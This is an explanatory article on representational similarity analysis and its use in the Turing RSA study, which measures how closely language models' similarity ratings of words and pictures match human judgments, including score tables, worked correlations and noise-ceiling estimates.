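# Representational similarity analysis as a measure of alignment between humans and AI systems

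## What does representational similarity analysis compare?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems organise the same set of items. The systems can be two people, two species, a brain and a computer model, or a person and a chatbot. A researcher presents the items to both systems, measures how differently each system treats the two items in every pair, and correlates the two sets of differences. If both systems treat cows as similar to goats and different from telephones, the correlation is high, whatever the systems are made of. Neuroscientists named the method in 2008, and researchers in psychology and machine learning have since adopted it. Mattson Ogg, Michael Wolmetz and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed a variant called Turing RSA, which applies the method to the language models behind chatbots by prompting them for similarity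 ratings.

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. This differs from value alignment, which is the goal of building a model that fits human values. A system could organise animals and appliances exactly as people do without getting any closer to that goal.

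### The trouble with matching units

A picture of a cow activates many neurons at once. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat the whole pattern of activity as a point in a space where each neuron's activity is one coordinate. Each picture gets its own point. An artificial neural network can be described in the same way, with the activations of its units as the coordinates. Comparing the brain's coordinates for the cow directly with the network's would require knowing which neuron corresponds to which unit.

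Usually, the units of one system can't be matched one-to-one with the units of another. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) point out that this is true even within a species, because individuals have different numbers of neurons. Their study also compared different kinds of measurement. They recorded single cells in monkeys with electrodes, but scanned humans with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, here about two millimetres on a side. Researchers can try to learn a mapping from one set of units to another, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit warn that this is hard and generally requires a separate set of experimental data. When the human data are similarity ratings, there are no human units to map.

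A 2025 tutorial, *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, illustrates RSA by comparing two cities. Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo differ enormously in area but could still have similar layouts. To compare the layouts, one could measure the distances among the town hall, the main station, the university and the airport in each city, then check whether the same pairs of landmarks are close together in both. This requires corresponding landmarks but not corresponding streets. In RSA, the items serve as the landmarks.

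### From second-order isomorphism to RSA

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman set out the underlying idea in 1970. They argued that the relations among mental representations should match the relations among the things represented. The representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light or the taste of a persimmon, but it need not itself be square. They called this match a second-order isomorphism, where an isomorphism is a correspondence that preserves structure. An older view of the mind held that the isomorphism was between each thing and its own representation, so whatever represents a square in the head would have to be roughly square.

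The idea suited psychologists, who could not inspect a representation directly but could ask people how alike two things seemed. They were already using such judgments in multidimensional scaling, which Muttenthaler and colleagues describe as arranging items in a space so that more similar items lie closer together.

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, brought the approach to neuroscience as a general framework. They wanted to connect three branches of the field (measuring brain activity, measuring behaviour and building computational models), but kept running into the problem of which unit in one corresponds to which unit in another. They proposed computing a dissimilarity matrix for each system, a table of how differently the system treats each pair of items, and comparing these tables instead of the activity patterns themselves. Shepard and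 Chipman had used a second-order comparison to relate the world to the mind. RSA uses the same kind of comparison to relate two systems, so a good match means that the systems agree with each other, though both may be wrong about the items.

In the monkey study from the same year, for example, Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same 92 pictures of objects to two monkeys and four people, and compared activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that handles the later stages of object vision. The monkey matrix came from 674 neurons, the human one from 316 voxels per person. In both, the dissimilarities tended to be large between animate and inanimate objects and particularly small among faces. The finer pattern of similarities within each category also matched. For about two-thirds of the pictures, the dissimilarities to the other 91 correlated significantly between the species. The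 two pictures that matched least were an eggplant and a human head seen from behind, the only two that the human participants had described as ambiguous. Two monkeys and four people are a small sample, but the two matrices came from separate experiments with separate analyses, so a shared processing step cannot explain the match.

### Building and comparing the matrices

The first step is to choose the items, and a poor choice can undermine the rest of the analysis. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an experimenter looking for a brain response to the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones are green, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. The same problem applies to a dissimilarity matrix, which can only reflect distinctions that the items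 contain.

The researcher then fills in one matrix for each system, with the same items in the same order along the rows and columns. The diagonal pairs each item with itself and normally holds zeros. If the dissimilarity from cow to goat equals that from goat to cow, and likewise for every other pair, the triangles above and below the diagonal hold the same values, so the researcher needs only one of them. For k items, that triangle has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four items and 4,186 for the 92 pictures in the monkey study. The researcher then writes out the triangle from each matrix as a list, and the correlation between the two lists is the alignment score.

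For brain activity, the number in each cell is a distance between the patterns that two items evoke. A popular choice is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two patterns. Another is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. For an artificial network, the researcher computes the same distances from the activations in one of its layers. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) uses both sources. It builds matrices for 24 objects from fMRI, electrodes on the scalp and the layers of a neural network, then relates these matrices to one another with Spearman correlations.

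Behaviour is the third source. Participants can supply the dissimilarity directly by rating how alike two items are. Kriegeskorte and Kievit also mention indirect measures, such as how often people confuse two items or how quickly they tell them apart. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe an early study that compared human similarity judgments of images with activations in the final layer of image-recognition networks and found significant correlations. Later work on such networks, up to 2021, often found that models that were better at recognising objects agreed less well with human judgments, so the score measures something that accuracy does not.

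The three sources are not interchangeable, even within one species. Kriegeskorte and Kievit show two human matrices side by side, one from activity in the inferior temporal cortex and the other from people's explicit judgments. Both separate animate from inanimate objects and faces from bodies. The judgments also separate human from nonhuman and man-made from natural, divisions that the brain matrix does not emphasise in the same way. A matrix of brain activity shows which distinctions the activity carries, but not whether later processing uses them. Pohl and colleagues call such use functionality and count it as a separate part of the case for calling something a representation.

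### A worked example with four items

Which correlation should the researcher use? Diedrichsen (2020) points out that dissimilarities typically have no units, so a model cannot predict their values, only their ratios or their ranks. One side may be in ratings from 0 to 100 and the other in distances between activation patterns, and nothing guarantees a straight-line relation between them. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that researchers often turn to Spearman's rank correlation, r_s, in such cases. It replaces every value with its place in the order and measures how far the two orders agree. When no values tie, the formula is

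r_s = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs of items (not the number of items) and d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. With ties, which are common when people rate in round numbers, the researcher gives tied values their average rank and computes an ordinary Pearson correlation on the ranks.

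In this example with invented numbers, people and a model have both produced dissimilarities between four items (cow, goat, phone and stove). The scale runs from 0 (the same) to 100 (nothing in common).

| Pair | People | Model | Rank, people | Rank, model | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow–goat | 20 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| phone–stove | 60 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| cow–stove | 80 | 90 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| goat–stove | 85 | 99 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
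| cow–phone | 95 | 97 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| goat–phone | 98 | 95 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences sum to 8. With n = 6, r_s = 1 − (6 × 8)/(6 × 35) = 1 − 48/210 = 0.771.

All of the disagreement comes from one swap in the ranking. People put the goat and the phone furthest apart, while the model puts the goat and the stove furthest apart. The model's ratings for these two pairs are nearly equal, at 95 and 99. The Pearson correlation, which does take the size of the gaps into account, is 0.971 for the same data. Neither correlation is more correct than the other, but they measure different things, so someone who reads that a model "correlates at 0.77 with people" needs to know which one was used.

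A score of 0.771 is weak evidence that the two matrices are similar. Textbook significance tests for correlations assume independent observations, but the six pairs are not independent, because every item occurs in three of them. The usual remedy, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe, is to shuffle the item labels of one matrix many times and count how often a shuffled matrix scores as well as the real one. Four items allow only 24 labellings, so all of them can be checked. Four labellings, including the true one, reach 0.771, so a random labelling would do as well one time in six. The shuffles also show how much the score depends on the two categories. All eight labellings that keep the two animals together and the two devices together score above 0.5, and none of the other sixteen exceeds 0.15, so a model that distinguished only animals from devices would already appear fairly similar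 to humans.

A score of 1 is generally unattainable because people disagree with one another and no single matrix can match them all. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, which *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) describes as "the performance the true (data-generating) model would achieve".

### What drops out of the comparison

RSA avoids the matching problem by discarding information, starting with the identity of the units. Renumbering the neurons in a brain region leaves every distance between patterns unchanged. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, describe the matrix of these distances as a summary that abstracts from the roles of individual neurons and characterises how well the stimuli can be told apart.

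With Euclidean distances, a good deal more goes. Rotate the whole cloud of points, shift it, or turn it into its mirror image, and the matrix does not change. Two networks could therefore spread the same information over their units in quite different ways, with one unit devoted to animals in the first and no such unit anywhere in the second, and still have identical matrices. For someone who wants to know whether two systems draw the same distinctions, this is what makes the method useful. For someone who wants to find the unit responsible for a particular behaviour, or to alter it, the matrix is the wrong place to look. (The correlation distance has blind spots of its own: it disregards the overall level of activity in a pattern.)

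The comparison stage discards scale. Schütt and colleagues require that a measure of agreement between two matrices not change when one of them is multiplied by a constant, because data and models usually have no common unit. Using ranks discards even more, leaving only the order. In the example, the model's six ratings could be 1, 2, 3, 6, 5 and 4 on the 100-point scale instead of 10, 70, 90, 99, 97 and 95, and r_s would still be 0.771. A model with those lower ratings would treat a goat and a stove as almost the same thing, which is obvious from the ratings but does not affect the rank correlation.

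## How closely did the tested models match people?

The best models in the Turing RSA study score about 0.78 against people on words and about 0.70 on pictures. The leaders have changed as the study has grown. Ogg and Wolmetz (2024), in *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, reported scores on words of 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 0.70 for GPT-4. A preprint from October 2025, whose chat models dated from 2023 and 2024, put GPT-4o first. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, kept the older models and added some from 2025, two of which now lead.

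The human word ratings come from a 2014 neuroscience study in which eight people judged how related the words in each pair were. The study used 67 words, such as "goat" and "stove", which make 2,211 pairs. Ogg and colleagues gave the models the same words and instructions and asked them to rate each pair from 0 to 100. Each chat model did the task 24 times, each time under a different assigned name, such as Ms. Olson. The researchers averaged each model's 24 runs into one dissimilarity matrix and the eight people's ratings into another. The group-level score is the Spearman correlation (r_s) between the two matrices.

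### Scores for words

The table gives scores for 15 of the systems over all pairs, pairs within a category (such as cow and goat), and pairs across categories (such as cow and phone). GloVe and BERT can't answer prompts, so their matrices come from distances between word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model.

| Model | Developer | All pairs | Within categories | Between categories |
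|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 0.776 | 0.859 | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.765 | 0.856 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | 0.743 | 0.840 | 0.552 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 0.736 | 0.747 | 0.601 |
| Llama-4 | Meta | 0.712 | 0.787 | 0.548 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.706 | 0.814 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0.696 | 0.780 | 0.511 |
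| Gemma-2-9b | Google | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.474 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.647 | 0.784 | 0.437 |
| GloVe | Stanford | 0.643 | 0.801 | 0.485 |
| Llama-3-8b | Meta | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.377 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.293 |
| Llama-2-7b | Meta | 0.245 | – | – |
| BERT | Google | 0.188 | – | – |

The overall scores are correlations that differ significantly from zero, even after a correction for the large number of comparisons. This doesn't show that GPT-4o (0.740) matches people better than GPT-4o-mini (0.736), and a different group of eight people could easily reverse the order. Ogg and colleagues write that ranking models was not their main goal.

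Larger and newer versions of a model usually score higher. Meta's Llama models rise from 0.245 for Llama-2 to 0.712 for Llama-4, though the Llama-4 model in the table is also much larger. The two exceptions are Google's Gemma-3-12b, which at 0.619 scores below the older and smaller Gemma-2-9b, and GPT-5.2, which scores below GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. GPT-5.2 falls behind GPT-4o because it does much worse between categories (0.498 against 0.598), although it does better within them (0.814 against 0.781). A more capable model can therefore match people less closely, as researchers had already found with image-recognition networks.

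BERT's score of 0.188 may be low because BERT computes a word's embedding from the sentence around it, and this task presented words without sentences. The score is therefore weak evidence about how well BERT handles words in sentences.

The models also resemble one another more than they resemble people. GPT-4o's matrix correlates at 0.865 with that of GPT-4, which the same company made, and at 0.825 with that of Gemma-2-9b, a small model from a competitor. Its correlation with the human matrix is only 0.740. Noise probably accounts for part of the gap, because an average over eight people who disagree is less stable than an average over 24 runs that mostly agree.

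Repeating the GPT-4o measurements is getting harder. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers through its API, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Ogg and Wolmetz ran their GPT models through Microsoft's Azure service instead. According to an answer on Microsoft's support site, standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions on Azure end on 31 March 2026, after which requests return errors.

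### Where the models and people part ways

The 67 words fall into four categories: humans and their body parts, animals, natural objects, and man-made objects. Of the 2,211 pairs, 556 join two words from the same category. The models do worst on the other 1,655 pairs, about three-quarters of the total, which join words from different categories.

Some of this drop was likely anyway, because people also see little relation between the items in most cross-category pairs, and when the real differences between pairs are small, noise in the ratings more easily scrambles their order. But Ogg and colleagues also found a systematic difference, with the high-scoring models rating most cross-category pairs near zero while people made distinctions among them. This lowers a rank correlation in particular, because a model that rates both "ear and goat" and "ear and hammer" 0 has tied two pairs that people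 may put in a clear order.

The models did pick up some connections across categories. Most of the high-scoring models rated chef and stove as related, as well as chef and garlic, ear and phone, and monkey and banana. In each pair, one thing is used with, by or for the other. The models mostly missed relations between parts and wholes. People rated eye, ear and finger as similar to most of the animals, and the models generally did not, although Llama-4 and GPT-5-mini came a little closer.

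The instructions covered this case by telling participants to count two words as related if one named a part of the other, such as bark and tree. Goats have ears, so people followed the instructions on this pair and the models did not. Goats have no fingers, though, so the rule can't explain all of the difference between people and models. Ogg and colleagues suggest that people may have considered hierarchical or relational features that the models mostly didn't use, and they recommend further experiments with words chosen to distinguish between the possible explanations.

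### How much machinery does a high score need?

GloVe, which dates from 2014, gives each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from how often words occur near one another in a large body of text. It can't read instructions, hold a conversation or reason, yet it scores 0.801 within categories, ahead of GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Among models with published within-category scores, only GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.2 score higher.

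Statistics about which words occur together are therefore enough to produce a score of about 0.8 within categories. Anyone who argues from such a score that a chatbot understands animals as people do would have to accept the same argument for GloVe.

The task may also suit GloVe unusually well. Participants were asked to treat words as related if they might appear together in a sentence or occur in similar contexts, such as river and canoe. GloVe's vectors are built from very similar information, namely how often words appear near each other in text. Co-occurrence would presumably have been a poorer guide if the question had been which objects weigh about the same, or which ones a child could lift.

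Does GPT-4o then match people only because it has absorbed the same word statistics? A partial correlation gives a rough answer. It estimates how well two sets of ranks agree once the part that a third set can predict has been taken out. GPT-4o correlates with people at 0.740, GloVe correlates with people at 0.643, and GPT-4o correlates with GloVe at 0.700. The partial correlation between GPT-4o and people, holding GloVe constant, is

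(0.740 − 0.643 × 0.700) / √((1 − 0.643²)(1 − 0.700²)) = 0.53.

GloVe therefore can't account for a good deal of GPT-4o's agreement with people. The same calculation in reverse gives GloVe 0.26, so the old word vectors still contain a little of the human ordering that GPT-4o's ratings lack. These figures suggest that the improvement over GloVe is more informative than the raw score, though they don't show how GPT-4o arrives at its ratings. If so, the cross-category column matters most. GPT-5-mini scores 0.141 higher than GloVe there, but only 0.058 higher within categories.

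In the table, Gemma-2-9b scores below GloVe both within categories (0.691 against 0.801) and between them (0.474 against 0.485), but higher overall (0.658 against 0.643). This is possible because a model's overall score also rises when it ranks same-category pairs above cross-category pairs where people do, regardless of how it orders the pairs within each group.

### Scores for pictures

For the picture tests, the researchers used 55 of the 67 objects and two sets of images. One set, from the 2008 monkey study, shows each object cropped on a grey background. The other, from the THINGS database, has more natural photographs of objects in their surroundings. Models that accept images rated the similarity of each pair of pictures from 0 to 100.

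No one had asked people to rate these pairs in the same way, so the comparison uses a model of human behaviour called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding). SPoSE was fitted to a large number of human choices in an odd-one-out task, where participants see three items and pick the one least like the other two. It assigns an embedding to each of more than 1,800 objects, and the distances between embeddings are used in place of human dissimilarity ratings.

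GPT-4o scored 0.545 on the grey-background pictures and 0.606 on the natural photographs. GPT-5-mini scored 0.619 and 0.690, and Llama-4 scored 0.564 and 0.567. Most models did slightly better on the photographs, perhaps because these look more like the images in their training data. As with words, agreement was weaker between categories than within them. On the grey-background pictures, GPT-4o scored 0.645 within categories and 0.309 between them.

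AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, is the equivalent of GloVe for pictures. After training on Ecoset, a collection of images chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people, it scored 0.564 on the photographs, above GPT-4o-mini (0.537) and level with Llama-4. It scored only 0.407 on the grey-background pictures, well below all of these.

The researchers tested whether the models would do better if they put the pictures into words first. Each simulated participant (one complete run of the task by a model) described every picture and then rated the pairs from its own descriptions, without the images. The three older OpenAI models all improved.

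| Model | Grey background, from picture | Grey background, from description | Photograph, from picture | Photograph, from description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.545 | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.653 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.533 | 0.592 | 0.537 | 0.665 |
| GPT-4-Vision | 0.518 | 0.635 | 0.529 | 0.613 |

GPT-4o's content filter blocked the pictures of the man and the apple in the grey-background description task, so its first two scores don't cover exactly the same pairs. Ogg and colleagues report a significant gain in the larger set of models too, but a gain in every comparison could not have produced their test statistic, so there must have been exceptions.

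The models may have matched people more closely with text than with images because they are better with text, or because SPoSE has one embedding per kind of object, not per picture. Ogg and colleagues consider the second explanation the likely one for a related result. SPoSE has a position for "dog" but doesn't represent the colour of the particular dog in the photograph or the way it is facing. A model that represents such details will score lower against SPoSE, even if a person looking at the same two pictures would notice them too. Describing the picture in words removes some of this detail, and only the object's name is left when the bare word is used.

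GPT-4o's scores rise from 0.545 or 0.606 with pictures to 0.610 or 0.653 with descriptions and 0.686 with words alone. GloVe, which doesn't process images, scores 0.678. Since GloVe outscores GPT-4o with pictures, the measure probably reflects knowledge about kinds of objects more than vision. Weak image processing may also contribute to GPT-4o's lower scores with pictures, and the description experiment can't separate the two explanations.

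### Agreement between words and pictures

The same method can test whether a system organises objects the same way when it reads their names as when it sees them. People's word ratings match SPoSE at 0.729. GPT-4o's word ratings match its picture ratings at only 0.478 for the grey-background set and 0.527 for the photographs. GPT-5-mini reaches 0.625 on the photographs. Its published figure for the grey-background set is 0.478, identical to GPT-4o's, and may be left over from the earlier version. Ogg and colleagues conclude that people were more consistent across text and images than the models were.

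It is hard to draw that conclusion from these numbers because the human and GPT-4o figures are based on different comparisons. The human figure compares word ratings with SPoSE, a smoothed summary of many choices about kinds of objects. The GPT-4o figure compares word ratings with ratings of one particular picture per object. The question also changed, from how *related* two things were in the word task to how *similar* they were in the picture task. A monkey and a banana are closely related but don't look much alike, so a participant who answered both questions correctly would give them different ratings.

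A fairer comparison uses word ratings from both people and models, and measures each against SPoSE. People score 0.729, GPT-4o scores 0.686 and GPT-5-mini scores 0.749, so the human advantage over GPT-4o shrinks and the advantage over GPT-5-mini disappears. To show that people are more consistent across the two formats than the models are, researchers would need people to rate the same pictures under the same instructions as the models.

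### Names and temperature

The researchers had assigned names to make the runs differ, as people do. To check whether the names had other effects, they repeated the word task without the names and titles. Scores rose for ten of the eleven models in the comparison. GPT-4o rose from 0.740 to 0.758, and GPT-3.5 gained the most, from 0.456 to 0.521. Only GPT-5-mini's score fell, from 0.776 to 0.774.

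These changes are small, and the two versions of GPT-4o's matrix, with and without names, correlate at 0.941. But the changes are about as large as many of the gaps between models. GPT-5-nano scores slightly higher than GPT-4o with names (0.743 to 0.740) but lower without them (0.748 to 0.758). Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both had the same prompt, and even then a difference of 0.02 is weak evidence that one matches people better.

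It is unclear why a name lowers the score. A model told to answer as Ms. Olson may depart from its default answers in ways unrelated to the eight people in the human sample, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this. For pictures, the effect was inconsistent. Without names, GPT-4o's score on the grey-background set fell from 0.545 to 0.521, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.533 to 0.570.

The researchers ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the word task at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Temperature made almost no difference to the group score.

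| Temperature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.451 | 0.687 |
| 0.7 | 0.464 | 0.692 |
| 1.0 | 0.456 | 0.696 |
| 1.5 | 0.454 | 0.699 |

Averaging probably explains why. A higher temperature makes a model's answers vary more, so one run may rate the pair cow and goat 70 and the next 85. If the answers vary about equally in both directions, the mean over many runs stays roughly the same. The group score depends only on that mean, so it barely changes, even though the individual runs agree less with one another.

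## How much of the gap is disagreement among people?

GPT-4o's best score on the word task is 0.758, which is 0.242 short of a perfect match. By a rough estimate, a quarter to a third of that shortfall comes from disagreement among the eight people whose ratings set the standard. The rest comes from differences between the model and what the eight have in common.

In *Turing Representational Similarity Analysis (RSA)*, an earlier version of the same study, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) correlated each person's word ratings with every other person's. Across the 28 pairs of eight people, the correlations ranged from 0.364 to 0.654, with a median of 0.504. When they correlated each person's ratings with the average of the other seven, the range was 0.430 to 0.720, with a median of 0.586.

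GPT-4o's scores of 0.740 and 0.758 are above both ranges, so the model matches the human average better than any of the eight people matches the average of the rest. This doesn't make GPT-4o more typical of humans than a person is, because one person's ratings include careless slips and passing whims, while GPT-4o's matrix is an average over 24 runs, in which most of that kind of variation cancels out. It would be fairer to compare GPT-4o with the average of a second group of eight people.

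### Estimating the noise ceiling

In the usual form of RSA, the researcher correlates the model's matrix with each person's matrix and averages the correlations. The noise ceiling is the average that a perfect model would get, and Schütt and colleagues describe how to put upper and lower bounds on it.

For the upper bound, the researcher finds the matrix that scores best, on average, against these same people. If the measure is the Pearson correlation, this is the average of their matrices after rescaling each to the same variance. This bound is too high because each person's quirks are included in the average they are compared with. For the lower bound, the researcher averages only some of the people and tests the result on those left out. This bound is too low because an average of a few people is noisy.

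A model that reaches the ceiling could still be wrong in ways that these data can't reveal but more data might.

The correlations between each person and the other seven are close to a lower bound of this kind. But they apply to matching one person at a time, whereas the study's main scores compare one average with another. Averaging eight people removes much of their disagreement, so the ceiling for those scores is higher. Ogg and colleagues don't report that ceiling, but their median of 0.504 is enough to estimate it.

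### A rough ceiling for the word scores

The figures in this calculation are back-of-the-envelope estimates, not published results. Suppose that each person's ratings are the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part that is the person's own. If the shared part makes up a fraction r of the variance, two people will correlate at r. Averaging k people keeps the shared part whole and divides the variance of the other part by k. The shared fraction of the average is then

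r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. With r = 0.504 and k = 8, it gives 4.032/4.528 = 0.89. This number is called the reliability of the average, and it is also the correlation to expect between this group's average and that of another eight people.

A perfect model of the shared part would have no noise of its own, so it would score higher than a second group of people. Its expected score is the square root of the reliability, or 0.94. Dividing GPT-4o's 0.758 by this ceiling gives 0.80, an estimate of how well the model would match the average of a very large number of people. For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation raises 0.776 to 0.82.

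| Comparison | Estimate from r = 0.504 | Measured median |
|---|---|---|
| One person and another | – | 0.504 |
| One person and the average of the other seven | 0.66 | 0.586 |
| One person and a perfect model | 0.71 | – |
| One person and the average of all eight | 0.75 | – |
| The average of eight and that of another eight | 0.89 | – |
| The average of eight and a perfect model | 0.94 | – |

The third row lies between the second and the fourth, which correspond to the lower and upper bounds that Schütt and colleagues describe.

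The estimate in the second row is 0.08 higher than the measured value, which is a reason for caution. The calculation uses a median where it should use a mean, treats all eight people as equally reliable, and applies a formula for Pearson correlations to ranks. The last problem probably matters because the researchers averaged the raw ratings before ranking them, so one person's rating of 60 can lift a pair above many others even if the other seven people rated it zero, meaning they saw no relation.

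The error changes the answer only slightly, because averaging over eight people makes the ceiling fairly insensitive to r. If we work backwards from 0.586 instead, r is 0.41, the reliability is 0.85 and the ceiling is 0.92, which raises GPT-4o's corrected score from 0.80 to 0.82. Disagreement among people still explains some, but less than half, of GPT-4o's shortfall.

This ceiling is for all 2,211 pairs together. People may agree much less about pairs from different categories, where most of the true differences are small. If two people typically correlated at only 0.25 on those pairs (an invented figure), the ceiling there would be 0.85, and GPT-4o's between-category score of 0.598 would rise to 0.70 after correction. Human disagreement could therefore explain more of the gap in the models' weakest results than in their overall scores. Correlating the eight people's judgments with one another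 on only the between-category pairs would settle this without new data.

The same correction doesn't work for the picture scores because SPoSE, which stands in for people there, has no individual matrices to compare. Ogg and colleagues report that SPoSE predicts people's odd-one-out choices up to that task's noise ceiling. This supports using SPoSE as a stand-in, but it doesn't give a noise ceiling for ratings of particular pictures.

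### Noise or real differences?

The calculation does not separate two reasons why people's ratings differ, noise and stable differences between people. Because of noise, a participant might rate monkey and banana 70 today and 50 tomorrow. A stable difference arises if another participant always rates the pair low, as she might if she judges relatedness by category, since a monkey is an animal and a banana is a fruit.

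Each person rated each pair only once, so the data can't separate noise from stable differences between people. If the disagreement is all noise, the eight people have the same underlying matrix, and the average is the best available estimate of it. No model can then be expected to exceed the single-person ceiling of 0.71 for a typical person. If the disagreement is all stable, there are eight different matrices, and the average may not describe any one person well. A model fitted to one person's judgments could then exceed the ceiling.

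Having people repeat the ratings would show how much of their disagreement is noise and how much is stable. If people's second ratings matched their own first ratings at about 0.5, no better than they match a stranger's, the disagreement would be nearly all noise. If they matched at 0.9, most of it would be stable. The full task took three sessions per person, but repeating a few hundred of the pairs would probably be enough.

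The model data come closer to including repeated ratings. Each simulated participant rated every pair in both orders ("cow and goat" and "goat and cow") and each word against itself, for 4,489 ratings in all, while the people saw each pair in only one order. Researchers could therefore check how consistent a model run is with itself, though the order of the words might also affect the rating.

### Simulated participants agree too much

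The researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to compare the spread among model runs with the spread among people. The ICC estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items (here, the word pairs) rather than from the raters. An ICC of 1 means all raters gave the same answers, and an ICC near 0 means their answers have almost nothing in common.

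The study used the agreement version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which also falls when one person's ratings are higher overall than another's. If one person rates three pairs 10, 20 and 30, and another rates them 40, 50 and 60, their rank correlation is 1 but their ICC is only 0.18.

The eight people had an ICC of 0.49. The runs of GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were much more uniform. GPT-3.5 was closer to the human figure, with ICCs of 0.58 to 0.71 across versions of the experiment, and the small model Gemma-7b was closest, at 0.42. But these two models scored poorly against the human average, at 0.456 to 0.521 for GPT-3.5 and 0.502 for Gemma-7b. Ogg and colleagues conclude that no model combined a human level of variation with a high score against the human average.

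Even a model that combined them might not vary as people do. A program could reach an ICC of 0.49 by mixing the right average with random numbers, but a good simulated sample should also disagree about the same pairs as people. If people all see hammer and pliers as related but are split over eye and goat, the runs should be split over eye and goat too. A researcher could test this by measuring the spread of ratings for each pair, once across people and once across runs, and correlating the two lists. With eight people, each spread would be a rough estimate, but there would be 2,211 pairs to compare.

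Raising the sampling temperature is a limited remedy because of the same problem. It makes the runs agree less by adding randomness to each answer, which can imitate people's careless mistakes but doesn't give any run a consistent view of its own.

The researchers assigned names to supply that, but the names had little effect because a surname and a title give the model little information about how someone relates words. Crossing eight surnames with three titles (Ms., Mr. and Dr.) gave 24 participants. For GPT-4, the average matrix with names correlates at 0.965 with the one without. GPT-3.5 changed more, with a correlation of 0.882. OpenAI's content filter also flagged the question to GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini for some combinations of the surnames Kim, Nguyen and Jeanbaptiste with the words pineapple, woman and cow, presumably by mistake, and the researchers skipped those trials.

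Ogg and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier work on simulated participants. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots' responses in behavioural tasks fell within the range of human variability, while Petrov and colleagues (2024) found that prompts describing individuals did not substantially change how well models matched human behaviour. The two results are compatible, because 24 identical answers near the human average would all fall within the human range.

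If a model's answers barely vary between runs, that does no harm when the aim is to estimate an average, but it is a problem when the model is meant to replace human participants in a study. An average rating of 50 can mean that everyone chose 50, or that half chose 0 and half chose 100. A researcher who pilots a questionnaire on such a model won't find out which questions divide people.

### How well does one run match one person?

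The best match between a simulated participant and a person was 0.633, just below the best match between two people, 0.654. This comparison favours the models, because their best match is drawn from 192 such pairs per model, while there are only 28 pairs of people.

The typical match is more informative. From the estimates above, GPT-4o's average matrix should correlate with a typical person's at about 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57, or 0.53 with the lower value of r. Two people's matrices typically correlate at 0.504. So GPT-4o's average matrix probably predicts how a person will order the pairs slightly better than another person's matrix does. This is again because the average has little noise, not because GPT-4o represents the words more accurately.

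A different analysis appears to contradict this. The researchers used t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map so that similar lists tend to be close together. The people mostly formed a tight cluster and the model runs generally formed separate ones, though the Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini runs were near the people.

This is probably because the map reflects the ratings themselves and not just their order. A model that rates nearly all cross-category pairs close to 0 will be far from people on the map, even if it ranks the pairs similarly. The positions should also be read with some caution, since t-SNE preserves neighbours better than distances, and the researchers filled in missing ratings with 50. Still, the separate clusters suggest that a rank correlation doesn't capture differences that would make it easy to tell a model's answers from a person's.

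### Is the score better than chance?

The word pairs are not independent, because each of the 67 words occurs in 66 of them. A participant who reads "kiwi" as the bird instead of the fruit can therefore shift 66 entries of the matrix.

Ogg and colleagues tested whether each correlation differed from zero, using a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Comparing their 33 systems takes 528 tests, so the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0001. They don't name the test that produced the p-values. If it treated the pairs as independent, any correlation above about 0.08 would be significant, even after the correction.

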